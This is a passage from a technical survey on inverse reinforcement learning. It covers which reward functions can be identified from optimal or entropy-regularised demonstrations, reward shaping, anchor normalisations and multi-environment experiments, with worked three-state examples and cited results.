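The definition works because Ψ is the optimal value function of R₂. Every state has at least one action that is optimal under R₁, so the largest left-hand side in each state equals Ψ(s). This is the Bellman equation for R₂, which has only one solution. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂, and by the definition they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ can serve as Ψ.

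For example, the change from (0, 0.2, 1) to (0.9, 0, 1) passes the test with Ψ = (9.9, 9, 10). Under the new reward, moving to C is worth 0.9 + 9 = 9.9 from A, 9 from B and 10 from C. These values equal Ψ, and all the other moves are worth less.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a policy which takes every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward exactly up to optimality-preserving transformations. Knowing the whole set of optimal policies gives the same information. If a demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time and always goes to C, then no other action is optimal, and the observer can rule out constant rewards. Constant rewards remained in Ng and Russell's feasible set because their demonstrator could break ties in any way. Skalse and colleagues concede that requiring the demonstrator to take every optimal action may be demanding, but an observer who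 wrongly assumes this makes a mild mistake. The observer may infer that an optimal action is bad because the demonstrator never took it, but will not infer that a bad action is optimal.

They also assume that the demonstrator's probabilities depend only on which actions are optimal. Otherwise a demonstrator could in principle encode its entire reward function in the decimal digits of a single probability.

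### How the classes fit together

It is easiest to compare these changes by what they do to the optimal values V(s) and to the gaps G(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a), where a gap is the loss from taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards:

| Change | Optimal values | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state redistribution | unchanged | unchanged |
| Potential shaping | V − Φ | unchanged |
| Scaling by c > 0 | cV | cG |
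| Optimality-preserving transformation | any values | zero gaps stay zero, positive gaps stay positive |

The optimality-preserving transformations contain all the others. Potential shaping contains the constant shifts if the process never ends, and redistribution contains all changes to impossible transitions. Potential shaping and redistribution overlap only when the potential Φ is zero everywhere, because any other potential changes the optimal values. A noisy demonstrator's choices depend on the size of the gaps between action values as well as their sign, so they are consistent with fewer rewards.

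A change can keep the rewards in the same order without belonging to any of these classes. In the earlier environment where the agent can reach B only from A, with rewards of 0 in A and 1 in C, an agent in C should stay as long as B's reward is at most 1.11. Raising B's reward from 1.1 to 2 keeps the ranking of the three states and leaves A's reward at 0, but the detour through A is now worth 17.2, compared with 10 for staying.

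Even when a transformation preserves optimality, an agent that is nearly optimal under the new reward can do much worse under the original. Suppose the reward in the original environment changes from (0, 0.2, 1) to (0, 0.999, 1). The best policy is still to go to C, but an agent that stays in B forever loses only 0.009 compared with the best policy under the new reward, and 7.2 under the original. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning algorithms often miss the global optimum, and suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies. Scaling, potential shaping and redistribution all preserve this ranking.

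### Endings and discount factors

The telescoping proof assumes that the agent acts forever. If the process can stop, even a constant shift can change the best policy. Suppose the process ends once the agent collects the reward of C. For an agent in B, staying there is best, because it is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, while going to C is worth only 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Subtracting 0.2 from every reward makes staying worth 0 and going to C worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent should leave. The shift penalises every step the agent takes, which favours finishing early.

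Skalse and colleagues deal with this by requiring Φ to be zero in terminal states. If Φ is 2 everywhere else, shaping subtracts 0.2 from each ordinary step and 2 from the last one. That 2 equals the discounted total of losing 0.2 on every step from then on, so finishing early no longer has an advantage. Staying in B is again better than going to C, with a value of 0 rather than −0.9.

A fixed time limit causes a similar problem, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish after a finite number of steps. In the environment where the agent can reach B only from A, with the usual rewards (0, 0.2, 1), suppose an episode starts in A and lasts two steps. Going to C earns 0.9 in total, and going to B and staying earns 0.18. Shaping with Φ(B) = 3 adds 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 for an agent that ends in B, which makes B the better choice. The agent receives the bonus for entering B, but the episode ends before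 it receives the penalty for leaving.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition that prevents this. In an episode of N steps, the remaining shaping reward at step t adds up to γ^(N−t)Φ_N − Φ_t, and its expected value must not depend on the action the agent takes at that step. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode satisfies this condition. Without discounting, Klassen requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state it cannot leave, and that Φ is zero there.

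The shaping term must also use the agent's own discount factor. Suppose a designer adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), with no γ, to the rewards of an agent that discounts by 0.9, and sets Φ(B) = 9. An agent that moves from C to B and stays there gains 9 on entering and never loses it. This plan is worth 1 + 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8, more than the 10 for staying in C. With the correct term, the plan is worth 2.8, as it was before shaping. Two rewards that are equivalent under one discount factor can therefore have different best policies under another.

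### Potentials that depend on time or actions

Forbes, Wang and colleagues also review extensions of the original theorem. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended it to potentials that change over time, using γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t). The sum still telescopes because the potential used on entering a state is the same one used on leaving it a step later. Only −Φ(s₀, 0) remains, and the agent cannot influence it.

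Potentials that depend on the action can change the best policy. In 2003 Wiewiora and colleagues proposed adding γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) to the reward, where a′ is the agent's next action. The discounted sum of these terms telescopes to −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the agent's first action. The action-values become Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. Suppose Φ is −1 for moving from A to B and 0 for everything else. Moving from A to B then appears to be worth 9.28 and moving to C 9.00, but adding Φ back lowers the value of moving to B to 8.28. An action-dependent potential can help a learner that knows Φ, but an observer who recovered the shaped reward and simply optimised it would wrongly choose B over C.

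Much recent work on shaping concerns intrinsic motivation, which gives an agent bonuses for exploring, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar states. These bonuses usually depend on the agent's whole training history, so the original theorem does not cover them. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) extended potential shaping to bonuses that depend on more than the state. Methods of this kind later subtract each bonus, in one version all at once at the end of the episode. A shaping method can preserve the optimal policy and still make it hard for an agent to learn. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, and none did better than the ordinary exploration bonus, which is not guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy.

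Their alternative gives up the potential form. It changes a bonus only if the bonus would make a suboptimal action look optimal or an optimal action look suboptimal, and then only enough to prevent this. The condition resembles that of Skalse and colleagues. The gaps may change size as long as zero gaps stay zero and positive gaps stay positive. Forbes, Wang and colleagues prove that every non-trivial environment has harmless bonuses that their earlier potential-based methods could not produce. This does not contradict the 1999 converse, because the adjustment depends on the optimal values in a particular environment. In practice the agent has to estimate those values with neural networks while it learns, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the game, the method did better than the exploration bonus alone.

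*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods whose rewards change during training. The classical guarantee covers a fixed potential, and Bahrpeyma examines when it still holds in modern systems that rescale rewards or reuse stored experience. A transition stored early in training may include a bonus from a potential that has since changed, in which case the potential terms may not cancel. It is still an open question how quickly a bonus can change without making learning unstable.

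## Do noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones?

An optimal demonstrator in the three-state example always goes to C, whether C is slightly better than B or far better. An entropy-regularised demonstrator with temperature λ = 1 goes to A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.215, 0.257 and 0.528 from any state. It goes to B more often than to A, so an observer can also tell that B is the better of those two moves, and by how much.

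### How a frequency measures a value

This demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability exp((Qλ(s, a) − Vλ(s)) / λ), where Vλ(s) = λ log Σ exp(Qλ(s, a) / λ) is the soft value of the state. Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state removes Vλ(s):

λ log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = Qλ(s, a) − Qλ(s, b)

From any state, moving to C is worth log(0.528 / 0.215) = 0.90 more than moving to A, and moving to B is worth 0.18 more than moving to A. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the same calculation with 1/β in place of λ gives the differences between ordinary action-values.

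In the economists' model, a hidden payoff sometimes makes the agent choose A even though C is better on average. This happens less often when C's advantage is larger, so the share of choices that go to A measures that advantage.

Noisy choices reveal the size of reward differences only if the demonstrator makes large errors less often than small ones. Consider a demonstrator that takes the best action 80% of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. Its choice frequencies are the same whether action B is slightly worse than action C or far worse, so they identify only the best action. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about noisy comparisons between trajectories. Boltzmann noise carries cardinal information (how much better one action is than another, as well as which is better), but many other kinds of noise do not.

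Measuring a difference also takes far more data than finding the best action. After 100 choices in one state, the estimate of the 0.18 difference between moving to B and moving to A has a standard error of about 0.29, so B could easily look worse than A. After 10,000 choices, the standard error is about 0.03. Even 10,000 choices are not enough if the demonstrator is nearly perfect. At λ = 0.05, it would go to B about once in 1.8 million choices, so its record would in practice look like an optimal demonstrator's.

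### Which rewards fit a noisy policy?

Differences between action-values are not yet rewards, because an action-value combines the immediate reward with the value of everything that follows. Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what this leaves undetermined. Write f(s, a) for the expected immediate reward of taking a in s, and E[v(s′)] for the average of a function v over the possible next states. The formula for the policy and the Bellman equation together give

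λ log π(a | s) = Qλ(s, a) − Vλ(s) = f(s, a) + γE[Vλ(s′)] − Vλ(s)

The observer knows everything here except f and Vλ. Solving for f shows that any reward that produces π must have the form below, with its own soft value function as v. The theorem adds that every choice of v works:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s)

To check this, take any v, compute f from the formula, and guess that v is the soft value function of f. The action-value of a is then f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] = λ log π(a | s) + v(s). The soft value of the state is

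λ log Σ exp(log π(a | s) + v(s) / λ) = v(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s) = v(s)

because the probabilities sum to one. So v satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this equation, like the ordinary one, has only one solution, so the guess was right. The policy for f is then exp((λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − v(s)) / λ), which is π(a | s). The formula requires every action to have positive probability, and an entropy-regularised demonstrator with finite rewards always meets this requirement.

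Rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator have the same form, V(s) − γE[V(s′)] minus a gap for each action, but the observer knows only whether each gap must be zero. When the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, −λ log π(a | s) replaces the gap, and the observer can measure it.

The three-state example has nine unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair. The three probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy provides six independent numbers and leaves three unknowns, v(A), v(B) and v(C). With n states and k actions, the policy provides n(k − 1) independent numbers for nk unknown rewards, which leaves one free number per state.

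Setting v to the demonstrator's actual soft values, (15.38, 15.58, 16.38), returns the true reward. For moving from A to B, the formula gives −1.36 − 0.9 × 15.58 + 15.38 = 0, which is the true reward in A. Setting v = 0 fits equally well and gives a reward of −1.54 for choosing A, −1.36 for choosing B and −0.64 for choosing C, whatever the current state. An agent with this reward has a soft value of zero in every state, so it has no reason to look ahead and considers only the immediate reward for each choice. Cao and colleagues argue that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a short-sighted demonstrator like this.

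Replacing v by v − Φ adds γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to f, which is potential shaping averaged over the next state. If the reward may also depend on the next state, next-state redistribution is possible too. Skalse and colleagues prove that no other ambiguity remains for a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with known β or an entropy-regularised one with known λ. Noisy choices therefore rule out the optimality-preserving transformations that change the size of the gaps, such as the one from (0, 0.2, 1) to (0.9, 0, 1).

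Their result assumes that the observer knows the policy in every state. An observer who has only trajectories also cannot determine the rewards of transitions that the demonstrator can never reach.

The gain matters if somebody closes the way to C. An observer who has watched the noisy demonstrator can then predict that it will choose B over A with probability 0.545. Every reward that fits the earlier behaviour, including the short-sighted one, gives this prediction, because the remaining moves lead to the same places as before and shaping still has no effect.

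The prediction fails if the effects of the actions change. Suppose the action that led to C now leads to B, and vice versa. An agent with the true reward would switch actions to reach C, while an agent with the short-sighted reward would keep choosing the old action and arrive in B.

### Stronger preferences or less noise?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the temperature λ. If λ is unknown, data from one policy cannot determine the scale of the reward. Multiplying λ, v and f in the theorem by any c > 0 leaves the equation true, so a demonstrator with reward cR and temperature cλ behaves identically to one with reward R and temperature λ. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the same trade-off holds between the size of the reward and 1/β.

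Suppose a second demonstrator goes to C with probability 0.71, B with 0.17 and A with 0.12. It might have the reward (0, 0.4, 2) and λ = 1, or the reward (0, 0.2, 1) and λ = 0.5. Either it cares twice as much as the first demonstrator about where it ends up, or it is half as willing to give up reward for randomness. An observer needs to know which is true to compare how much the two demonstrators would gain from a change.

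Losing the scale is harmless for computing an optimal policy, so most work fixes it by convention. Kang, for example, sets λ = 1, which corresponds to fixing the spread of the economists' hidden payoffs. The free number per state is harder to deal with, and there are several ways to remove it without leaving the environment. (Observing the same demonstrator in other environments is a separate approach.)

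### Fixing the payoff of one action

Economists usually fix the payoff of one action in each state by assumption. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that this is enough to identify the reward. Kang also credits them with an earlier version of the theorem above, stated in economic terms, in which two rewards with the same choice probabilities differ only by that kind of function of the state. Rust described the identification problem for these models in 1994.

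Suppose the observer knows that some action, the anchor, pays zero in every state. Different states may have different anchors. The reward then follows in three steps:

1. The log-ratio of each action's probability to the anchor's gives the difference between their action-values.
2. Setting f to zero for the anchor in the theorem's formula gives v(s) = γE[v(s′)] − λ log π(anchor | s), where the average is over the states that the anchor leads to. This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor, so it has exactly one solution.
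3. Putting this v back into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

In other words, the anchor supplies one equation per state, which is exactly the number of unknowns left over.

The method works the same way if the anchor's payoff is a known number other than zero. For example, an analyst studying when a bus company replaces its engines could look up what a new engine costs and use replacement as the anchor. In many other applications, nobody knows the payoff of any action, and setting the anchor's payoff to zero is only a convention.

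In the three-state example, suppose the observer adopts the convention that moving to A always has zero reward. This is false, because every move out of C has a reward of 1 and every move out of B has a reward of 0.2. Step 2 gives v = 15.38 in all three states, and step 3 gives a reward of 0 for moving to A, 0.18 for moving to B and 0.90 for moving to C. The recovered reward therefore depends on the action the agent takes instead of the state it is leaving.

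Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it does not limit which behaviour the model can explain. That is correct within one environment, and the anchor still makes no difference to predictions if somebody closes the way to C. But if somebody rewires the controls, an agent with the normalised reward still presses the action that used to lead to C, because the 0.90 is attached to the action rather than to C itself. Predicting behaviour after such a change therefore treats the anchor's payoff as a factual claim, which needs evidence.

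### Rewards that depend only on the state

A different assumption is that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does. The formula must then give the same f(s) for every action in s. Subtracting it for one action from the same formula for another gives

λ log [π(a | s) / π(b | s)] = γ(E[v(s′) | s, a] − E[v(s′) | s, b])

The action no longer has a reward of its own, so any preference between two actions must come from where they lead. In the three-state example, the log-ratios are 0.18 for B over A and 0.90 for C over A. Dividing by γ = 0.9 gives differences in value of 0.2 and 1. Every state offers the same moves, so here the rewards differ by the same amounts, and the observer recovers (0, 0.2, 1) up to a constant.

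If λ is unknown, the reward differences are 0.2λ and λ. The observer still learns that B's reward lies one fifth of the way from A's to C's, which an optimal demonstrator's choices could not show.

The assumption is partly testable. The log-ratios give six equations, two from each state, for two unknown differences in value. If the ratios from different states had been inconsistent, no state-only reward could have explained the behaviour. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only explanation exists exactly when the whole system has a solution. For a policy that fails the test, they suggest a least-squares solution, which makes the fitted reward depend on the action as little as possible. Passing the test does not prove the assumption, because the short-sighted reward (−1.54, −1.36, −0.64) depends only on the action and produces the same policy.

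Even a state-only reward may not be identifiable, because in some environments the agent never faces the choices needed to identify it. Suppose a commuter chooses between several workplaces every morning and between several homes every evening. The commuter compares workplaces with one another and homes with one another, but never a home with a workplace. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 0.9 to the reward of every home and subtracting 1 from the reward of every workplace leaves all choices the same, because the 0.9 gained at home exactly offsets the discounted loss at work one step later. We therefore can't tell from the choices whether the commuter would rather be at home or at work.

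Cao and colleagues state a general condition for deterministic environments. A state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. All states are linked in the three-state example because A leads to all three. The commuter's homes and workplaces form two separate groups with no link between them, so the commuter's reward is not identifiable up to a constant.

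When transitions are random, links between states are not enough. With only one action, every state might be reachable from every other, but the demonstrator makes no choices and so reveals nothing. The theorem therefore also requires each state to have as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Fu and colleagues (2018) had given a similar result, but Cao and colleagues say its conditions on the actions are imprecise and, on some readings, too weak.

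Fu and colleagues' result was the theoretical basis for adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works with neural networks. It trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learning agent, while the agent learns to fool the classifier. The classifier's score has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where g is meant to capture the reward and h to absorb the shaping. Kang works out that when training succeeds perfectly, the classifier cannot tell the agent's transitions from the demonstrator's, and its score equals log π(a | s), the same short-sighted reward that an observer could have computed by counting choices.

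Splitting this score into a reward and a shaping term requires the same assumptions as before. Kang lists four: the reward depends only on the state, transitions are deterministic, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact optimum. If any of them fails, the reward is ambiguous again. The adversarial training helps with large problems, but it does not add information about the reward.

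### A reward that stays fixed until a known end

Choices made just before the end of a task are informative because future rewards have little or no influence on them. Kim and colleagues (2021) used this to identify rewards in deterministic environments. Cao and colleagues extended their result to random transitions and to tasks with a known final payoff.

Suppose a demonstrator in the three-state example starts in A, makes two choices and then stops, with no final reward. Only the immediate reward matters for the last choice. The demonstrator's reward depends only on the current state, so every move gives the same reward and the demonstrator chooses each with probability 1/3. An agent with the short-sighted reward would still choose C with probability 0.528. The last choice therefore rules out the short-sighted reward, without assuming beforehand that rewards are independent of actions.

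The first choice then shows how much the next state matters. The demonstrator will collect one more reward there, discounted by 0.9, so the log-ratios are again 0.18 and 0.90. Dividing by 0.9 gives the differences 0.2 and 1. The two choices determine the reward up to a constant if the observer sees enough episodes to estimate the probabilities at each step.

This works because the reward is the same at both steps. If the reward could change over time, the observer could choose v(s) separately for each step before the end, and the ambiguity would be as large as before.

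Cao and colleagues give two conditions for the general case. The first, full access, requires that after some number of steps the agent could be in any of the states. This excludes the commuter, who after an even number of steps is always in the same kind of place. The second condition uses the discounted number of visits that each sequence of actions makes to each state. With n states, there must be n sequences whose visit counts are linearly independent, so that the observer has enough different comparisons to solve for the n unknown values. Given full access, the second condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying the reward up to a constant.

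In a deterministic environment, both conditions are met if the agent can stay in its starting state, can reach every other state within d moves, and has a horizon of at least d + 1 steps. In the three-state example d is 1, so two steps are enough. If the agent cannot stay put, two round trips whose lengths have no common factor greater than 1 can also make a long enough horizon meet the conditions. One of the paper's examples has three states, with moves from A to B or C, from B to A, and from C to B. The round trips take two and three steps, and a horizon of seven is enough.

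The method needs many separate episodes, whereas an infinite-horizon analysis could use one long record. It also assumes that the observer knows when the demonstrator expects the episode to end and what each final state is worth. In the two-step example, a demonstrator that expected to continue past the second step would favour C in its last choice, and the observer would wrongly conclude that moving to C gives more immediate reward.

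### What can finite data estimate?

Once a normalisation picks out one reward, statisticians can study how quickly an estimate approaches it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) does this for continuous states and a finite number of actions. The theorem's formula still holds, with an arbitrary function v on the continuous state space replacing the list of n numbers.

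To get a single target, Belomestny and colleagues choose, among the rewards that fit, the one with the smallest average square, weighting each state and action by how often the demonstrator visits it. In the three-state example, this reward is 0.40 for staying in C, −0.55 for staying in A and −0.05 for moving from A to C. The rule resembles the convention of Jenner and colleagues, but its weights come from the demonstrator's visits, so two demonstrators with the same reward but different temperatures can have different targets. Belomestny and colleagues therefore describe their target as a representative of the rewards that fit and do not claim that it is the true one.

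The method first estimates the policy by maximum likelihood, which is the same as learning to copy the demonstrator, and then computes the target reward from that estimate. The second step adds little error when the observer knows the transition probabilities exactly. Most of the difficulty lies in estimating choice probabilities over a continuous space. If the action-values vary smoothly, with a smoothness index of 2 (roughly, two derivatives), the squared error falls in proportion to N^(−4/(4 + d)), apart from logarithmic factors, where N is the number of observed steps and d is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving the squared error therefore takes about 2.8 times as much data in two dimensions and about 11 times as much in ten. A matching lower bound shows that no method can achieve a faster rate in N without further assumptions.

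Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this dependence on dimension by assuming much more about the reward. They assume it is a weighted sum of known features, so the observer only has to estimate the weights. Tasks have a fixed length, and both states and actions may be continuous. They prove that the squared error of the weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. If transitions are deterministic and the model of the demonstrator is correct, no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors.

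The guarantee covers only combinations of weights that affect behaviour. With one weight for each state in the three-state example, raising all three equally does not change behaviour, so the data cannot determine their overall level. Fixing the weight of A at zero removes this problem. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour detect unidentifiable directions in weight space from the curvature of the function that their method minimises. The function has no curvature along these directions, whatever the weights are, so an observer can find them without knowing the true reward. They also extend the identifiability results to continuous states and actions.

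Their method looks for weights under which the recorded behaviour falls least short of the best policy. This problem is always convex, even when transitions are random, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a minimum that is only local. Maximum likelihood may use the data more efficiently when transitions are random, but its problem is then no longer convex in general. It is not known whether any method is both statistically optimal and fast to compute in that case.

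Their bounds hold even if the demonstrator's reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. In that case, the estimate approaches the best-fitting weights at the same rate.

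## Can watching the agent in several environments settle the reward?

Within one environment, the observer needs outside knowledge, such as the reward for some action, to narrow the set of possible rewards. Amin and Singh instead have the observer choose a series of environments with the same states, for instance by moving the walls of a mouse's maze, and watch the same agent in each. They assume that the agent is optimal and that its reward depends only on the state. A candidate reward must then satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities for every environment, so each experiment can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it.

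In the three-state example, closing the way to C is an experiment of this kind. The agent moves to B, so B's reward is at least as high as A's. In standard form, the reward must now be (0, b, 1), but b can still be any number from 0 to 1.

### What no environment can reveal

Experiments can determine everything about a state reward except a constant shift and, if the reward is not constant, its scale. Amin and Singh prove this by constructing, for any two rewards with different standard forms, an environment where their optimal policies differ.

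Suppose first that some state X is among the worst states under reward A but not under reward B. Let Y be a worst state under B, and suppose the agent chooses in every state between going to X and going to Y. An agent with reward B must always go to X, while for an agent with reward A, going to Y is at least as good as going to X. A similar choice works if the two rewards disagree about the best state.

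If the two rewards agree on both the best and the worst state, they must disagree about one in between. For example, one reward might give B 0.2 and the other 0.6. Given a choice between B for certain and a gamble that leads to C with probability 0.4 and otherwise to A, the agent with the first reward gambles and the agent with the second takes B.

### Finding the reward by halving

The same gamble can measure b. In a new environment, every state offers "B for certain" or "C with probability p, otherwise A". Whatever the agent picks, it will face the same two options again a step later, so only the reward of the next state matters. That reward is R(B) for the safe option and p on average for the gamble. The agent therefore gambles exactly when p exceeds R(B), for any discount factor above zero. The observer sets p to the middle of the remaining range and repeats:

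| p | Agent's choice | Remaining range for R(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | gamble | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | gamble | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | B | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | B | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.21875 | gamble | 0.1875 to 0.21875 |

Each experiment halves the range and so adds one binary digit of R(B). If we write 0 when the agent chooses the gamble and 1 when it chooses B, we get 0.00110, the first five binary digits of 0.2.

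With more states, Amin and Singh run many of these tests at once. They first pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in its pair. Each such experiment eliminates half of the candidates for the best state, and the remaining candidates are paired again. They find the worst state in a similar way. The observer then prevents the agent from leaving the best or the worst state, and in every other state lets it choose between staying and a gamble specific to that state. Each further experiment halves the range for all of these other states at once.

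The number of experiments therefore grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error in standard form. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.001, about 30 experiments are enough, with ten for each of the two knockouts and ten for the halvings.

This speed requires an observer who can set every transition probability and sees the agent's complete policy in each environment. Amin and Singh call such control over the environment unrealistic, but use it to show that the ambiguity comes from having too few environments and is not inherent in learning from behaviour.

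### Choosing from a limited menu

A real experimenter can build walls in a maze but cannot make a mouse jump from one corner to another. Walls still help the experimenter compare rewards, because they change distances. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.8 goes to a square y four steps away and stays there, when it could have reached a better square x in eleven steps. If the other squares give no reward, y's reward must be at least 0.8⁷ (about 0.21) times x's.

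Amin and Singh propose a greedy method for when only a limited set of environments is available. For each environment, they calculate how much of the feasible set's volume an experiment there would remove in the worst case, over all rewards still possible and all optimal policies for them. They run the experiment with the largest guaranteed reduction, update the feasible set and repeat.

Choosing environments greedily, one at a time, is nearly as good as planning the whole series. If the best strategy can guarantee to remove a volume V in n experiments, then at every stage some environment is guaranteed to remove at least 1/n of the part of V that remains. After B greedy experiments, the shortfall is at most a fraction e^(−B/n) of V, so getting within 1% of V takes at most about 4.6n experiments. However, the guarantee covers only volume, and a set of rewards with a tiny volume can still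 leave the reward of one state almost unconstrained.

Their test used the 10 × 10 grids described earlier, with one reward of 10 and five of 1. The simulated agent was optimal and had a discount factor of 0.8. They compared the greedy method with two ways of drawing mazes at random, one of which varied the density of walls between rows and columns. An exact greedy choice is too hard to compute, so the program picked the best of ten random mazes in each round and estimated volumes from 1,000 sampled rewards. The error is the largest mistake on any square, averaged over 20 simulations in which the observer saw complete policies:

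| Method | Experiments | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 16 | 0.97 |
| Greedy | 25 | 0.27 |
| Better of the two random methods | 25 | 0.97 |

All three errors are far below the 5 or more from a single environment. With an error of 0.97, a method can still miss one of the small rewards almost completely, but an error of 0.27 is small enough to tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 0. The random methods seemed to stop improving, perhaps because more typical random mazes added no new information about the reward.

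Even after 25 mazes, many rewards fitted the agent's behavior, and the program still had to use a version of Ng and Russell's margin rule to pick one. The results depended little on the penalty λ as long as it stayed below the rule's threshold, which was about 1 here.

### Two environments for a noisy demonstrator

Since an entropy-regularised demonstrator also reveals the size of its preferences, two environments can be enough. Cao and colleagues prove this for rewards that may depend on the action as well as the state, assuming that the observer knows λ. In a single environment, their formula for the reward leaves one free number v(s) per state. With two environments, the same reward must satisfy two versions of the formula. Setting them equal removes the reward:

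v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₂(s) + γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] = λ log [π₂(a | s) / π₁(a | s)]

The subscripts refer to the two environments, and E₁ and E₂ average over the next states that action a can lead to in each. The observer knows everything except v₁ and v₂. With n states and k actions, this gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns.

Adding c / (1 − γ₁) to every v₁(s) and c / (1 − γ₂) to every v₂(s) always leaves the left-hand side unchanged, and corresponds to adding c to the reward. Cao and colleagues call the pair of environments value-distinguishing if this is the only freedom. Formally, every solution must have a constant v₁ or a constant v₂ when the right-hand side is zero. They prove (Theorem 2) that for a value-distinguishing pair, at most one reward fits both policies, up to an additive constant.

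For example, suppose the observer watches the demonstrator with λ = 1 in the three-state environment, once with a discount factor of 0.9 and once with 0.5. Lowering the discount factor reduces the log-ratio of B to A from 0.18 to 0.10, and of C to A from 0.90 to 0.50. The choice probabilities are the same in every state, so the equations for different states give v₁(B) − v₁(A) = v₂(B) − v₂(A). Call this difference x. Subtracting the equation for moving to A from the one for moving to B gives

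−0.9x + 0.5x = 0.10 − 0.18, and therefore x = 0.2

The same calculation for C gives 1. Substituting these values into the formula for the reward gives (0, 0.2, 1) up to a constant, with no separate reward for the actions. An agent with the short-sighted reward would not have changed its behaviour.

### When two environments are too similar

The theorem requires only that the discount factors differ, so 0.9 and 0.89 would also satisfy it. The log-ratio of B to A falls from 0.18 to 0.178, and the observer divides this change by 0.01 instead of 0.4. After 10,000 choices under each discount factor, a typical error in the measured change is about 0.04. The resulting error in the estimate of x is 0.1 when dividing by 0.4 and 4 when dividing by 0.01, while the true value of x is 0.2. Reducing the error from 4 to 0.1 would take 16 million choices under each discount factor.

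In general, how much errors are magnified depends on the singular values of the matrix of coefficients on the left-hand side. A singular value is the factor by which a matrix stretches vectors in a particular direction. Solving the equations means dividing by these factors, so a small one magnifies errors. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant, so Cao and colleagues look at the ratio of the largest to the second-smallest. In the example, this ratio is about 7.5 for discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and about 360 for 0.9 and 0.89.

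### Counting independent equations

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test for a value-distinguishing pair that is easier to check than the definition. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the coefficient matrix has rank 2n − 1, meaning that there are 2n − 1 independent equations. In the three-state example, the required rank is 5. A third environment adds n unknowns and raises the required rank to 3n − 1.

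Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.9 and the second environment swaps the buttons that lead to B and C. This rules out the short-sighted reward, but the rank is only 4, because the button for A does the same thing in both environments. Adding 1 to the reward for every step in A and subtracting 0.9 each time the agent presses the button for A would not change its behavior in either environment. If the second environment rotates all three buttons, so that each leads somewhere new, the rank is 5 and the reward is identifiable.

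Changing only the discount factor identifies the reward in exactly those environments where a single demonstrator would reveal a reward that depends only on the state. The commuter's environment is not one of them, so this method cannot settle whether the commuter would rather be at home or at work.

Randomly generated environments usually differ enough. Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. But real environments often contain something the agent cannot influence, such as the weather. An agent may prefer sunny days, but if its actions don't affect the weather in any of the environments, that preference doesn't change its behavior, so no number of demonstrators can identify the reward completely.

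In one test, Rolland and colleagues modeled a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, so the required rank is 799, but two versions with different amounts of randomness gave a rank of only 552. They then assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of three known quantities: sales, remaining capital and investment. That assumption was enough to identify the reward exactly, including the constant, because no weighted sum of the three quantities is the same in every state.

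The rank can be misleading when the transition probabilities are estimated, because a tiny error can make dependent equations look independent. Rolland and colleagues require the second-smallest singular value to exceed ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix (in spectral norm, the largest amount by which the error can stretch a unit vector). In the three-state example, the condition holds for ε below about 0.18 with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, and below about 0.004 with 0.9 and 0.89.

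### Variation within a single environment

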